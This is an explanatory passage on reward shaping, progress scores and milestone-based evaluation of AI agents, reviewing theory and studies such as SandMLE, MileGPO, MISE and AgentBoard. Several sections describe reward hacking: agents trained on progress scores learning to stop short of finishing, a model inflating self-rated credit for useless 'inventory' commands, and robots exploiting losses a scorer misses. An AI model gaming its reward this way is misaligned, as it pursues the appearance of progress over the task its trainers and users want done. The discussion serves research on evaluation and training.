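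If the agent carries on forever and $\gamma$ is below 1, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero, and the shaped return is the task's own return minus $\Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't change its starting state, so shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's value and their ranking doesn't change. Likewise, at any later state, shaping subtracts the same number from the value of each available action, so the best action stays the best. Klassen points out that a nearly optimal policy therefore also stays nearly optimal.

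The proof relies on several conditions:

- The potential depends only on the state. A potential for "has held the key at some point" is allowed only if the state records that fact.
- The shaping reward uses the same discount factor as the return.
- The potential is bounded, which is automatic if there are finitely many states.
- The agent either continues forever with $\gamma$ below 1, or finishes in a state with a potential of 0. If $\gamma$ is 1, every policy must eventually reach such a state.

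Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A trainer who knows more about the environment may still be able to use such a change safely.

Subgoals fit this scheme well. In one of the paper's test tasks, the agent crosses a grid, collects four flags in order and then goes to the goal. The state records how many flags it has, $n$, and the potential is

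$$\Phi=-\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t,$$

where $t$ is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal. If $t$ is 40, the potential is $-36$ at the start, rises by 8 with each flag and is $-4$ after the fourth. This is an equally weighted progress score on a different scale. It treats the flags as equally far apart, which may be wrong, but the error can't change which policy is best.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives another reason why a bad potential does limited harm. For several common learning algorithms, shaping with a potential has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates of how good each action is, which experience then corrects. A poor potential can still waste a lot of training time, and a team that stops early may end up with a worse agent, because the theorem is about the best policy, not the policy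 a limited training run will find.

### What remains when an episode ends

Training runs and benchmark attempts end after a limited number of steps, so the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ doesn't disappear. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which this term changes which of two final states an agent prefers. The first state earns 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second earns 100 and has a potential of 10. The state before them has a potential of 0. With shaping, the agent earns $1000\gamma$ for the first and $100+10\gamma$ for the second, so it prefers the first whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

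Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero in whichever state a run ends, even if a time limit ends it. On its last step, the agent then loses whatever credit it has built up. For instance, an agent still holding the key when time runs out loses the 0.25.

This solution has an awkward consequence for measurement. The table shows three runs of the egg task from the first section. The potential is the share of subgoals met, which starts at 0 in each run, and there is no discounting.

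| Run | Task return | Shaped return, final potential kept | Shaped return, final potential set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the clean egg in the microwave | 1 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Cleans the egg and stops | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Opens the fridge and stops | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

For the two failed runs, the shaped return in the third column equals the progress score. An evaluator wants to keep this term, but Grześ has to remove it to make shaping safe. Without it, all failed runs score the same, and the shaped return shows only whether a run succeeded. A shaping reward that is safe for learning therefore can't also serve as a progress score.

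Discounting makes the leftover term even harder to use as a measure. With $\gamma=0.99$, a run that ends at 0.75 has a shaped return of 0.69 after 8 steps and 0.55 after 30. Two agents that leave the kitchen in the same state would get different scores if one took longer.

When every attempt at a task fails, the training method that Hu and colleagues describe has no differences in reward to learn from. Safe shaping doesn't help this method because it adds the same total to each failed attempt, though it can help methods that learn from individual steps. To rank whole failed attempts, a trainer needs a reward that the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover.

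### Can a progress score be safe to optimise?

Without that guarantee, training on a progress score can teach an agent to avoid finishing. Suppose an agent has met three of four subgoals, and its next action would complete the task 60% of the time but otherwise undo all its progress. If the score is the fraction of subgoals met in the final state, trying earns 0.60 on average and stopping earns 0.75. An agent trained to maximise the score learns to stop, and its success rate falls from 60% to zero.

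A bonus for finishing can make trying the last action score higher than stopping. Under TheAgentCompany's formula, which bases half the score on full completion, trying would earn 0.60 and stopping 0.375. But if the last action worked only 30% of the time, stopping would again earn more.

Skalse and colleagues ask whether any imperfect reward avoids such reversals. They compare a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which is the reward the agent is trained on. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average returns of policy $\pi$ under the two rewards. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

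$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if switching from one policy to another can improve the proxy score and make the true result worse. If no two policies allow this, the pair is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may still give two policies the same score when one is truly better.

Their example is a robot that cleans any combination of three rooms. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each room. The proxy is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any single room. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because it rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) more than cleaning the kitchen alone (worth 3).

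This example assumes that the robot has a fixed plan. If it can choose at random, the proxy can score a worse behavior higher even in the first house. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 from the proxy and is worth 1. A robot that cleans the kitchen on 90% of days and otherwise does nothing earns only 0.9 from the proxy on average, but its work is worth 1.8.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The result still holds if the agent uses only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

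The argument is simplest for an agent that can choose a plan at the start and remember it. Consider a mixed policy that, with probability $\lambda$, follows a plan that always finishes the task, and otherwise does nothing. Its success rate and progress score are both $\lambda$. A policy that always stops at 0.75 has a success rate of 0 and a progress score of 0.75. Any mixed policy with $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.75, such as 0.5, therefore has a higher success rate but a lower progress score than the policy that stops. The two measures avoid such disagreements only if every policy's success rate equals its progress score, in which case they rank all policies identically.

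A progress score that distinguishes between failed runs generally can't meet this standard. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the agent can reach every state, and that rewards depend only on the current state and action. A running maximum satisfies the last assumption only if the state records the highest score so far.

If the designer restricts the agent to a finite list of policies that differ in what they do, there is always a useful proxy that is unhackable but doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. All the deterministic policies in a finite environment form such a list, which is why the robot with a fixed plan could be safe. Language-model agents usually sample their actions at random, so the earlier, stricter result is more relevant to them.

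A proxy can be hackable without training going wrong, because a single pair of policies is enough to make it hackable, even if no training run would ever find them. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict for this reason. They also cite Pan and colleagues, who found that optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some published cases the true reward first rises along with the proxy and then collapses, so early success doesn't prove that a proxy is safe.

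Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition of reward hacking that is closer to what a trainer would notice. They start with a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. A policy optimised for the proxy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, an agent that finishes 10% of its tasks before training on a progress score and 30% afterwards would not be reward hacking, even if another reward could have raised its completion rate to 50%.

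Trainers can also limit how strongly a proxy affects the agent. ADMIRE, for example, reduces the weight of its milestone reward during training. Whether milestone rewards help in practice is an empirical question, and the results depend on what the experimenters count as success.

### Milestones that led to more medals

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained models to write machine-learning programs. Their system, SandMLE, generates small artificial tasks with 50 to 200 data samples each, so that running a program takes about 14 seconds instead of more than three minutes. The training set has 848 tasks. The reward for each attempt is the sum of these parts:

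| Condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Every step uses the required format (partial credit if only some do) | 0.1 |
| The agent produces a valid file of predictions | 0.3 |
| The predictions pass the median threshold | 0.1 |
| They reach bronze | 0.2 |
| They reach silver | 0.2 |
| They reach gold | 0.1 |

A well-formatted attempt with a valid but useless file can therefore score 0.4, and a model could in principle learn to produce nothing better. To find out whether the models had learned more, Zhou and colleagues tested them on 22 real competitions from the website Kaggle that were not used in training, and counted how often each model would have won a medal. For comparison, they also trained models with a sparse reward, which gave 0.1 for format and 0.9 for reaching gold. The table converts their percentages into numbers of competitions.

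| Model size (parameters) | Medals before training | After training with the sparse reward | After training with milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 3 (13.6%) | 3 (13.6%) | 5 (22.7%) |
| 14 billion | 4 (18.2%) | 4 (18.2%) | 5 (22.7%) |
| 30 billion | 3 (13.6%) | 3 (13.6%) | 6 (27.3%) |

The largest model won medals in three more competitions, doubling its medal rate, while the two smaller models gained two and one. These differences are too small to show that milestones work better for large models, and even the gain of three could be luck. Still, all three models improved, and the improvement was in medals rather than partial credit, which counts in favour of the method. Medals also make up half of the training reward, but the models were trained on different tasks from those used in the evaluation.

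The comparison with the sparse reward is less convincing, because the model gets that reward only for gold, while the test counts any medal. A model that reaches bronze for the first time learns nothing from it. A reward for any medal would also be sparse and would match the test, but Zhou and colleagues didn't try one. They also fine-tuned the largest model on example solutions to the 60 tasks that SandMLE uses to generate its own tasks. Without reinforcement learning, that model won five medals, one fewer than the model trained with milestones.

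The benefit also depended on the software that manages the agent's attempts. With one system, AIDE, the 30-billion-parameter model won three medals both before and after training, although Zhou and colleagues write that SandMLE consistently beat the untrained models. With another, AIRA, the model won four medals before training and six after.

### Milestones that needed correcting

In *MileGPO*, Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested milestones without writing any subgoals. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld's household tasks and on WebShop. The model attempts each task eight times, and a program merges the attempts into a map of the states the model visited. An existing method, GraphGPO, rewards each step according to how close it brings the model to a successful final state on this map. However, 54.4% of the pairs of actions from the same state tie in ALFWorld, and 72.7%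 in WebShop, so the rewards often don't show which action is better.

MileGPO adds credit for approaching milestones, which are states that successful attempts passed through, and subtracts credit for approaching "traps", which are states that recur only in failed attempts. But not every state on a successful path is useful. If all eight attempts opened the fridge and four succeeded, opening the fridge doesn't help predict which attempts will succeed. Cleaning the egg is a much better predictor if five attempts did it and four of those succeeded.

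The full method therefore gives more weight to milestones that are associated with success. It then checks whether the step into a milestone moved the agent closer to the goal and whether other actions from the same state did worse. Qian and colleagues removed these corrections in turn:

| Training method | ALFWorld success, unfamiliar tasks | WebShop success | WebShop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO, no milestones | 91.5% | 74.8% | 88.2 |
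| Milestones with equal weights | 89.7% | 73.8% | 87.4 |
| Milestones weighted by reliability | 90.9% | 77.2% | 87.9 |
| MileGPO, all corrections | 94.6% | 78.6% | 90.3 |

With equal weights, milestones did slightly worse than no milestones. Qian and colleagues conclude that milestone discovery alone can add noisy credit. The WebShop difference is well within the reported variation between test runs, but the ALFWorld difference is larger. Variation between test runs may not show how much the results would change if someone repeated the training.

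The full method completes more tasks, which is the strongest kind of evidence for an intermediate reward, but its gains are smaller when compared with other published results. The original GraphGPO paper reports 78.7% success on WebShop, about the same as MileGPO, while Qian and colleagues got only 74.8% when they ran GraphGPO themselves.

They also interpret the higher WebShop score as a sign of better partial progress. But most of the increase came from completing more purchases, since failed purchases scored about 53% with GraphGPO and 55% with MileGPO by the formula from the previous section. Failed purchases scored about 57% with GiGPO, a third method in the comparison.

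MileGPO's milestone credit doesn't meet the conditions of the theorem of Ng and colleagues, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. It uses potentials but ignores decreases in them, so an agent earns credit for approaching a milestone and loses none for moving away. The bicycle experiment had the same asymmetry. Success rates rose anyway, perhaps because the milestone credit is only a correction to a reward that is already higher in states close to the goal.

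### Rewards from an agent's own ratings

A model can also rate its own steps. Yao, Huang and colleagues (*Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, 2026) did this mainly in a text game where an agent explores a house, gathers ingredients and cooks a meal. The game awards points for a few actions, such as chopping a tomato, but none for useful preparation such as taking a knife. After each attempt, the model reads the whole trajectory and labels every action good or bad. A good label adds 1 to the action's reward, and a bad label subtracts 1.

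LLaMA3-8B, the model studied most closely, rated the "inventory" command good 81% of the time, although listing the items the agent is carrying rarely helps it cook anything. Like picking up the key again, the command reliably earned credit, and training on the self-ratings raised its share of the agent's actions from 8.5% to 24.3%.

Yao and colleagues' method, MISE, adds a reward for realistic ratings. Let $p_{\text{real}}$ be the share of the game's points that the agent earned and $p_{\text{self}}$ the share of its actions that it rated good. The calibration reward is

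$$r_C=2\,\mathrm{clip}\big(1.2-2\,|p_{\text{real}}-p_{\text{self}}|,\,0,\,1\big)-1,$$

where "clip" keeps the number between 0 and 1. A gap of 0.1 or less earns the full reward of 1, and a gap of 0.6 or more earns $-1$. If the agent got 20% of the points but approved of 60% of its actions, it earns $-0.2$. With this reward, "inventory" fell to 14.3% of actions, still well above its original share.

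The agent's scores on unseen games also improved:

| Training reward | Share of the game's points |
|---|---|
| No training | 17.2% |
| Game points only | 24.5% |
| Game points and random ratings | 19.0% |
| Game points and self-ratings | 25.6% |
| Game points and calibrated self-ratings (MISE) | 28.9% |

The uncalibrated ratings still helped a little, despite the extra inventory checks. They agreed with human labels more often than chance, on 65.9% of actions, compared with 72.3% for the calibrated ratings. A biased reward can therefore encourage a useless action and still improve the overall score if enough of its other ratings are right.

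Intermediate ratings made a larger difference on the science experiments in ScienceWorld. Training LLaMA3-8B on the environment's points alone lowered its test score from 31.8% to 20.0%. The score was 33.7% with self-ratings and 38.2% with calibrated self-ratings.

Yao and colleagues call these figures success rates, but they measure how much of each task the agent completed. An agent that chops the tomato but never cooks the meal still raises the average. The training reward includes the same points, so the agent was trained to increase the quantity being reported, which was not the case for the medals in SandMLE or the success rates in MileGPO. The gains may reflect more finished meals, more half-finished ones, or both.

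Calibration has the same limitation because it brings the model's ratings closer to the game's points, which are themselves a progress score. If a game gave too many points for chopping vegetables, an agent could rate its chopping highly, pass the calibration check and still leave the meal uncooked.

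## Do progress scores match what people mean by progress?

People use "progress" for at least four quantities that usually rise together. Suppose an agent has to collect last quarter's sales figures, write a report on them and email it to the sales director before a five o'clock meeting. The task has ten subgoals, and the last is to send the email. The whole task would take a person three hours, including one minute for the email. At four o'clock the agent saves the finished report in a folder and stops without sending it.

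| Meaning of progress | Value for this made-up run |
|---|---|
| Share of steps done | 9 of 10, or 0.90 |
| Chance of eventual success | 0, because the agent has stopped |
| Effort still needed | 1 minute of 180, or under 1% of the work |
| Value if work stops now | 0 to the director, who has nothing to read |

The four values depend on different facts. If the agent were still running, its chance of success might be 95%, with the other three values unchanged. If the email account were locked, the remaining effort could rise from a minute to an hour. A second agent that emailed the director a bare table of figures and then stopped would have completed fewer steps and left more work, but the director would probably prefer its result.

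AgentBoard's progress rate measures completion, the share of steps done, while repeated rollouts estimate the chance of success. Some models for robots predict the seconds left. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 models that judge robot behaviour. It recommends completion for accepting the work, time left for scheduling, and chance of success for deciding whether to intervene. A setback also affects these quantities differently. If a robot drops a cup that it will almost certainly pick up again, completion falls but the chance of success barely changes.

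### AgentBoard's comparison with human ratings

Ma and colleagues tested whether people would agree with AgentBoard's progress rate. For each of eight tasks, they took 60 trajectories produced by GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-67b. Four of the paper's authors read each trajectory with its task description and rated its progress as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, without seeing the automatic score. The human score was the average of the four ratings.

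The Pearson correlation between the two scores exceeded 0.95 on every task. This measure is 1 when the scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The raters also agreed substantially with each other. A score that often credited the wrong events would be unlikely to do so well on eight tasks, so the study is good evidence that AgentBoard's patterns and formulas measure what their designers intended.

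Some of the correlation comes from completed runs, which both people and the program can easily score at 1. Let $s$ be the share of completed runs. Suppose that the scores of failed runs have mean $m$ and variance $v$ on both scales, and that $\rho$ is the correlation among failed runs alone. The overall correlation is then

$$r=\frac{s(1-m)^2+\rho v}{s(1-m)^2+v}.$$

Across the benchmark, the three models completed about 28% of tasks, and their failed runs had an average score of about 0.30. If the standard deviation of the failed scores was 0.2, the overall correlation would be 0.77 even if the scores from people and the program were uncorrelated on failed runs. To reach the headline figure of 0.95, the correlation among failed runs would have to be about 0.78. That would still be clear agreement, but it is weaker than the headline figure, and failed runs are the ones where partial credit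 matters.

A high correlation also can't rule out a wrong scale. If the automatic score were always 0.60 plus 0.40 times the human score, the correlation would be 1, yet a run that people rated at 0 would score 0.60. The study therefore couldn't have detected such a high minimum score.

The choice of raters matters too. Four authors led the writing and checking of the subgoals, and all the raters belonged to the same team, which had already discussed what should count as progress. ScienceWorld's designers might have given quite different ratings. In their original scoring of the task to freeze orange juice, being in the same place as the juice is an optional subgoal, and such subgoals can be worth as little as 1 point out of 100. In AgentBoard's version, moving to the kitchen is one of five equal subgoals, so nearly the same step is worth 20%.

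The models date from around 2023. AgentBoard's tasks have only three to six subgoals or conditions on average, so a rater can nearly count them. Counting is much harder in a desktop task with hundreds of steps, and even OSWorld-Pro's trained annotators agreed less often about progress than about completion.

Someone who has to choose a percentage will probably estimate the share of steps done, as AgentBoard's program does. The person and the program would then both give the sales report a high score, even though an unsent report doesn't help the director.

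### Cases where the meanings come apart

An agent that explores may gain only information. Suppose an egg is equally likely to be in any of ten containers. At the start, the agent can expect to open 5.5 of them to find it. After opening five empty ones, it can expect to open three more. The expected remaining effort has fallen by almost half, but AgentBoard's score is still 0.

Ma and colleagues found that GPT-4 visited an average of 5.6 containers per household task, while CodeLlama-34b visited 0.125, or one container in every eight tasks. Finishing a task required visiting about three on average. Visiting more containers doesn't raise the progress rate until a search succeeds. Designers can reward gathering information when they know in advance what the agent has to learn. For example, one of AgentBoard's five subgoals for freezing orange juice is a thermometer reading. But they can't list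 the useful parts of a search this way when the agent is trying to find out where an object is.

Software menus cause a similar problem. Wang and colleagues describe an agent looking for an option among several unopened submenus. The subgoal may look impossible until the option appears, so a judge who stops the recording halfway can't tell a useful search from a hopeless one.

A code change can also be progress in one sense and a loss in another, as in OSWorld-Pro's example of a step that adds both a feature and a bug. Suppose a program has nine of the ten functions it needs, and a change adds the tenth but makes the program corrupt saved files. The agent has now written every function, but the program is worth less to its user than before the change. How much effort remains depends on how hard the bug is to find.

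When damage is irreversible, the share of steps done and the chance of finishing can disagree completely. If the agent writes six of ten sections of the sales report and then deletes the only copy of the figures it needs for the rest, the share of steps done stays at 0.60, but the chance of finishing falls to zero. Liang and colleagues note that a recovery system needs to know whether a setback can be repaired, and that credit for the current state doesn't provide this information.

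Detours have the opposite effect, because the score can fall while the agent gets closer to the goal. For example, in a block puzzle from planning research of the early 1970s, block C starts on block A, and block B is on the table. The agent can move one block at a time and has to put A on B and B on C. AgentBoard scores such puzzles by the share of goal conditions that are met.

| First move | Score after the move | Moves still needed |
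|---|---|---|
| None (starting position) | 0 | 3 |
| Put C on the table | 0 | 2 |
| Put B on C | 0.50 | 4 |

Putting B on C meets one of the two conditions immediately, but it leaves A under both other blocks, so the agent has to take the stack apart before it can finish. The move that scores nothing leaves the agent two moves closer to the goal than this one, which scores 0.50. Similarly, when a robot moves its hand back to get a better grip, a score based on distance from the goal position can count the movement as a loss.

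### Do people add up rewards or judge decisions?

Researchers often train reward models on human choices between two short segments of behaviour. The usual assumption is that people prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards, or partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far each segment departs from the best possible decisions, a quantity they call regret. When every action has a predictable result, the regret of a segment is

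$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\big[\text{partial return}+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big],$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest return an agent can still get from state $s$. The formula compares what was possible at the start with what the agent has collected plus what is still possible.

Suppose an agent is five steps from a goal in a corridor and each step gives a reward of $-1$, so $V^*$ is $-5$. If it takes two steps towards the goal, its partial return is $-2$ and $V^*$ is now $-3$, so its regret is 0. If it takes two steps away, its partial return is again $-2$, but $V^*$ is now $-7$, so its regret is 4. Judged by partial return alone, the two segments are equally good.

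Partial return can rank the worse segment higher. Knox and colleagues compare a car speeding towards a wall with one that scrapes a wall while escaping a crash. Only the second car has lost reward so far, so the first has the higher partial return. A model based on regret ranks the second higher because its driver acted well and the car is now safe.

Knox and colleagues tested which model fits real choices by recruiting people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the driving of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2 dollars depending on the road. Coins and roadblocks changed the total slightly. Participants read the rules and drove the van themselves, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of driving segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences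 from 50 participants.

A lower loss means that a model predicted the participants' choices better. The last column converts the loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the participant's choice.

| Model of preference | Loss | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret predicted the choices better, but neither model predicted them well. A separate test supports the idea that people consider more than the rewards collected. Knox and colleagues found that, among pairs of segments whose partial returns differed by the same amount, participants tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's prospects more.

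Knox and colleagues also used the preferences to train reward functions. With small sets of preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With large sets, both models led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model usually did slightly better. The comparison was fair to the partial return model, because the researchers collected a second batch of preferences solely to help it. Without that batch, it had led to worse driving than random moves.

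The participants knew the cost of every move and could see the whole map. Someone watching an agent repair unfamiliar software may not recognise a good decision, and the regret model assumes that people can. It also assumes that they judge decisions rather than luck, so they shouldn't think better of someone's decision to buy a lottery ticket because it won. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the researcher asks.

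A subgoal score works like partial return, since it adds up the credit an agent has collected. If people also consider the agent's final state, they will prefer a run that ends with the agent about to put the clean egg in the microwave over one that ends with the egg left on the countertop, although both score 0.75.

Regret wouldn't make a good progress score, though, because an agent that makes no mistakes has a regret of 0 throughout. The same problem can affect scores that a model learns from human preferences. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but developers assume they judge by partial return. The model then learns how much worse each action is than the best one available, and the developers treat that number as a reward. A flawless run would earn 0 at every step, so its running total couldn't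 show how far the agent had got.

### Time as a substitute for progress

Researchers who train robots often avoid human judgements by using the clock. They record a successful demonstration and label each moment with the share of the total time that has passed. In *Event2Reward* (2026), for example, the label is

$$y_t=\frac{u_t-u_b}{u_S-u_b},$$

where $u_t$ is the current time, $u_b$ the start and $u_S$ the moment of completion. The paper describes these labels as a "numerical proxy for progress" and uses them only on successful recordings. They cost almost nothing, and as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, point out, they rely on progress being closely enough related to time. Real work has plateaus while a robot waits, searches or lines up an object, and then sudden jumps.

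The labels can conflict even when every demonstration succeeds. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *SARM* that, in folding demonstrations, a fully flattened T-shirt could have a time label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Suppose folding takes 40 seconds once the shirt is flat. If flattening takes 10 seconds, the flat shirt's label is 10/50, or 0.2. If the shirt starts badly crumpled and flattening takes 160 seconds, the label is 160/200, or 0.8. A model trained on both recordings is trained to give the same flat shirt two different scores.

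Chen and colleagues had people mark the start and end of each stage, such as flattening. They then calculated the average share of time that each stage takes and used

$$y_t=P_{k-1}+\bar\alpha_k\tau_t.$$

Here $P_{k-1}$ is the total of the average shares for all earlier stages, $\bar\alpha_k$ is the average share for the current stage, and $\tau_t$ is the fraction of the current stage's time that has passed. In the two made-up recordings, flattening has an average share of 0.5, so the flat shirt now has a label of 0.5 in both. Within a stage, the label still depends only on elapsed time. Halfway through the 160 seconds of flattening, it is 0.25 even if the shirt is as crumpled as it was at the start.

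In a test on 36 real robot runs, SARM correctly classified 35 as successful, partly successful or failed. ReWiND, an earlier model that learns from time labels, got 27 right. All nine of its errors were on partly successful or failed runs, where time is a poor measure of progress. SARM also has a separate component that recognises stages, so better labels may explain only part of the improvement.

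ReWiND tried to teach its model about setbacks by playing successful videos backwards, but Liang and colleagues observe that a dropped object doesn't look like a video in reverse. Time labels have another limitation on tasks with required steps. *RoboLongR* (2026) notes that a high progress estimate doesn't establish that the robot met the earlier prerequisites.

Liang and colleagues built a larger test, RRM-Bench-1K, from 1,117 videos of robots attempting 52 tasks. Human annotators marked when each condition started and stopped being true. A program used these marks to produce one score for the current state of the task and another for the actions completed so far. The two scores ended at different values in more than a third of the attempts, so in robotics it matters in practice whether "progress" means work done or work that still holds.

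They then tested 27 models. One common measure, value-order correlation, is higher when a model's scores rise more consistently during successful videos. A clock that ignored the video got a perfect 1.000, better than every model, but detected none of the moments when the robot lost progress. RoboReward-4B had a correlation of 0.81 and recognised only 4% of these losses. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the best balance of precision and recall for losses, found 24% of them when it saw the whole video in order.

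In one video, a robot putting books back on a shelf knocks the shelf over after 19.6 seconds, and the correct score drops to zero. Five of the nine models that Liang and colleagues plotted lowered their scores when the shelf fell, but two ended with higher scores than before it fell. Misplaced objects were especially difficult to score, because carrying and releasing an object looks like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instructions.

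Training on time labels can't explain all of these errors. General-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol also missed most losses of progress, and RoboReward gives only five grades, too few to register small changes. But on attempts that lost progress or ended incomplete, nearly two-thirds of the models usually gave scores that followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. A benchmark of only successful demonstrations would hide this problem.

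### When a mismatch matters

A score doesn't have to match every meaning of progress to be useful. Zhang and colleagues say that a reward may be useful without being calibrated. Chen and colleagues used SARM to give more weight to the parts of demonstrations where the folding seemed to be advancing. A robot trained this way folded 83% of shirts that started flat, compared with 8% for a robot trained by ordinary imitation. The robot could learn from these scores even though they partly reflect average time.

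Choosing among finished attempts only requires ranking them correctly. In Liang and colleagues' test, RoboReward was among the best models at picking out completed attempts, although it missed almost every loss of progress along the way. It would therefore be poor at detecting setbacks while a robot is working, and a robot trained to maximise RoboReward's score could learn to exploit the losses it misses.

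The unsent report also shows the difference between diagnosis and usefulness. A score of 0.90 helps a developer because it points to the email step and suggests that one repair might fix many runs. The sales director needs to know how many reports will arrive, which the average score doesn't show. An agent that writes 100 reports and sends none averages 0.90, as does an agent that delivers 90 and never starts the other ten.

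## Can partial scores forecast success on tasks that agents rarely finish?

An agent that writes every report and sends none can average 0.90 without ever succeeding, so a high partial score doesn't by itself predict success. Evaluators most need to predict success when they test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether an agent could take over a company's network or set up its own computing infrastructure. Complete successes may be so rare in these tests that none appears in the sample. An agent that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of failing 100 attempts in a row. After 100 failures, evaluators can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 3%.

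A success rate of 0.1% is negligible for most purposes, but someone who can repeat the attempt 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues point out in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024) that even a low probability of success may be unacceptable for tasks with serious risks. Measuring a rate this low by counting successes would take thousands of runs, so evaluators look for information in the runs that fail.

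### Ten subgoals in a row

Suppose a task has $K$ subgoals that an agent has to meet in order, and that it meets each one with probability $p$ once it has met the one before. Its success rate $S$ and average progress $P$ are

$$S=p^K,\qquad P=\frac{p+p^2+\dots+p^K}{K}.$$

The table shows the results for ten subgoals.

| Chance of meeting each subgoal | Average progress | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
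| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

An evaluator who knew that all ten subgoals were equally hard could use the table to estimate the success rate from average progress. An average of 0.10 would imply a success rate of about one in 1,000, even if no run had finished. With 100 runs, the forecast would be fairly precise. The average would have a standard error of about 0.014, and one standard error either side gives success rates from 0.04% to 0.18%.

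A single hard step near the end can make this forecast far too high. Suppose an agent must meet ten subgoals in order and has a 0.8 probability of meeting each one it reaches. If the probability for the tenth is 0.01 instead, average progress falls only from 0.357 to 0.346, because few runs reach that subgoal and it is worth a tenth of the score. The success rate, however, falls from 11% to 0.13%. An evaluator who saw the 0.346 average and assumed that all steps were equally hard would forecast a success rate of about 10%, more than 70 times too high.

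Telling these two agents apart by average progress would take several thousand runs of each. Counting successes takes far fewer runs, because in 50 runs the agent without the bottleneck will almost certainly finish at least once, while the other has a 6% chance of doing so.

An average of 0.36 on ten ordered subgoals is compatible with any success rate from 0 to 36%. An agent that finishes the task in 36% of its runs and fails the first subgoal in the rest averages 0.36. So does an agent that meets the first nine subgoals in 40% of its runs and none in the rest, though it never finishes the task.

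Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by measuring, for each subgoal, the share of runs reaching it that pass it. But late subgoals get few tests. If agents have a 0.8 chance of passing each subgoal, only about 13 runs in 100 reach the tenth. In a security test in *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash at first seemed poor at reusing a state it had set up earlier. The checkpoints showed that it had mostly failed to reach that state, so its final success rate was weak evidence of how well it could reuse it.

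### The milestone method

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to test late steps as often as early ones. They divide a task into milestones that an agent has to pass in a fixed order. For each milestone, they start the agent as if it had already passed the earlier ones, run it several times and record how often it passes. The estimated success rate is the product of these conditional rates:

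$$P(\text{success})=P(M_1)\,P(M_2\mid M_1)\cdots P(M_n\mid M_{n-1}).$$

Evaluators can start the agent on a later milestone from a human-written solution to the earlier ones, as Phuong and colleagues did, or from a randomly chosen run in which the agent reached that point by itself.

If the assumptions hold, the gain in precision is large. For a task with ten milestones, each with a pass rate of 0.5, the true success rate is 0.098%. With 100 runs per milestone, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. If each milestone takes a tenth of the work of a full attempt, these runs take about as much work as 100 full attempts, which have a 91% chance of producing no successes. Højmark and colleagues prove that, for the same number of samples per estimate, the milestone method never has a higher variance than counting full successes.

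To check whether the estimates are also right on average, they used ten tasks that agents finish often enough for the success rate to be measured directly. Most involve short programs, puzzles or calculations, with two to eight milestones each. In one, the agent follows a trail of text files, each containing a puzzle whose answer leads to the next. The agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. They made 100 full attempts at each task and another 100 attempts at each milestone, starting from the end of a successful earlier stage.

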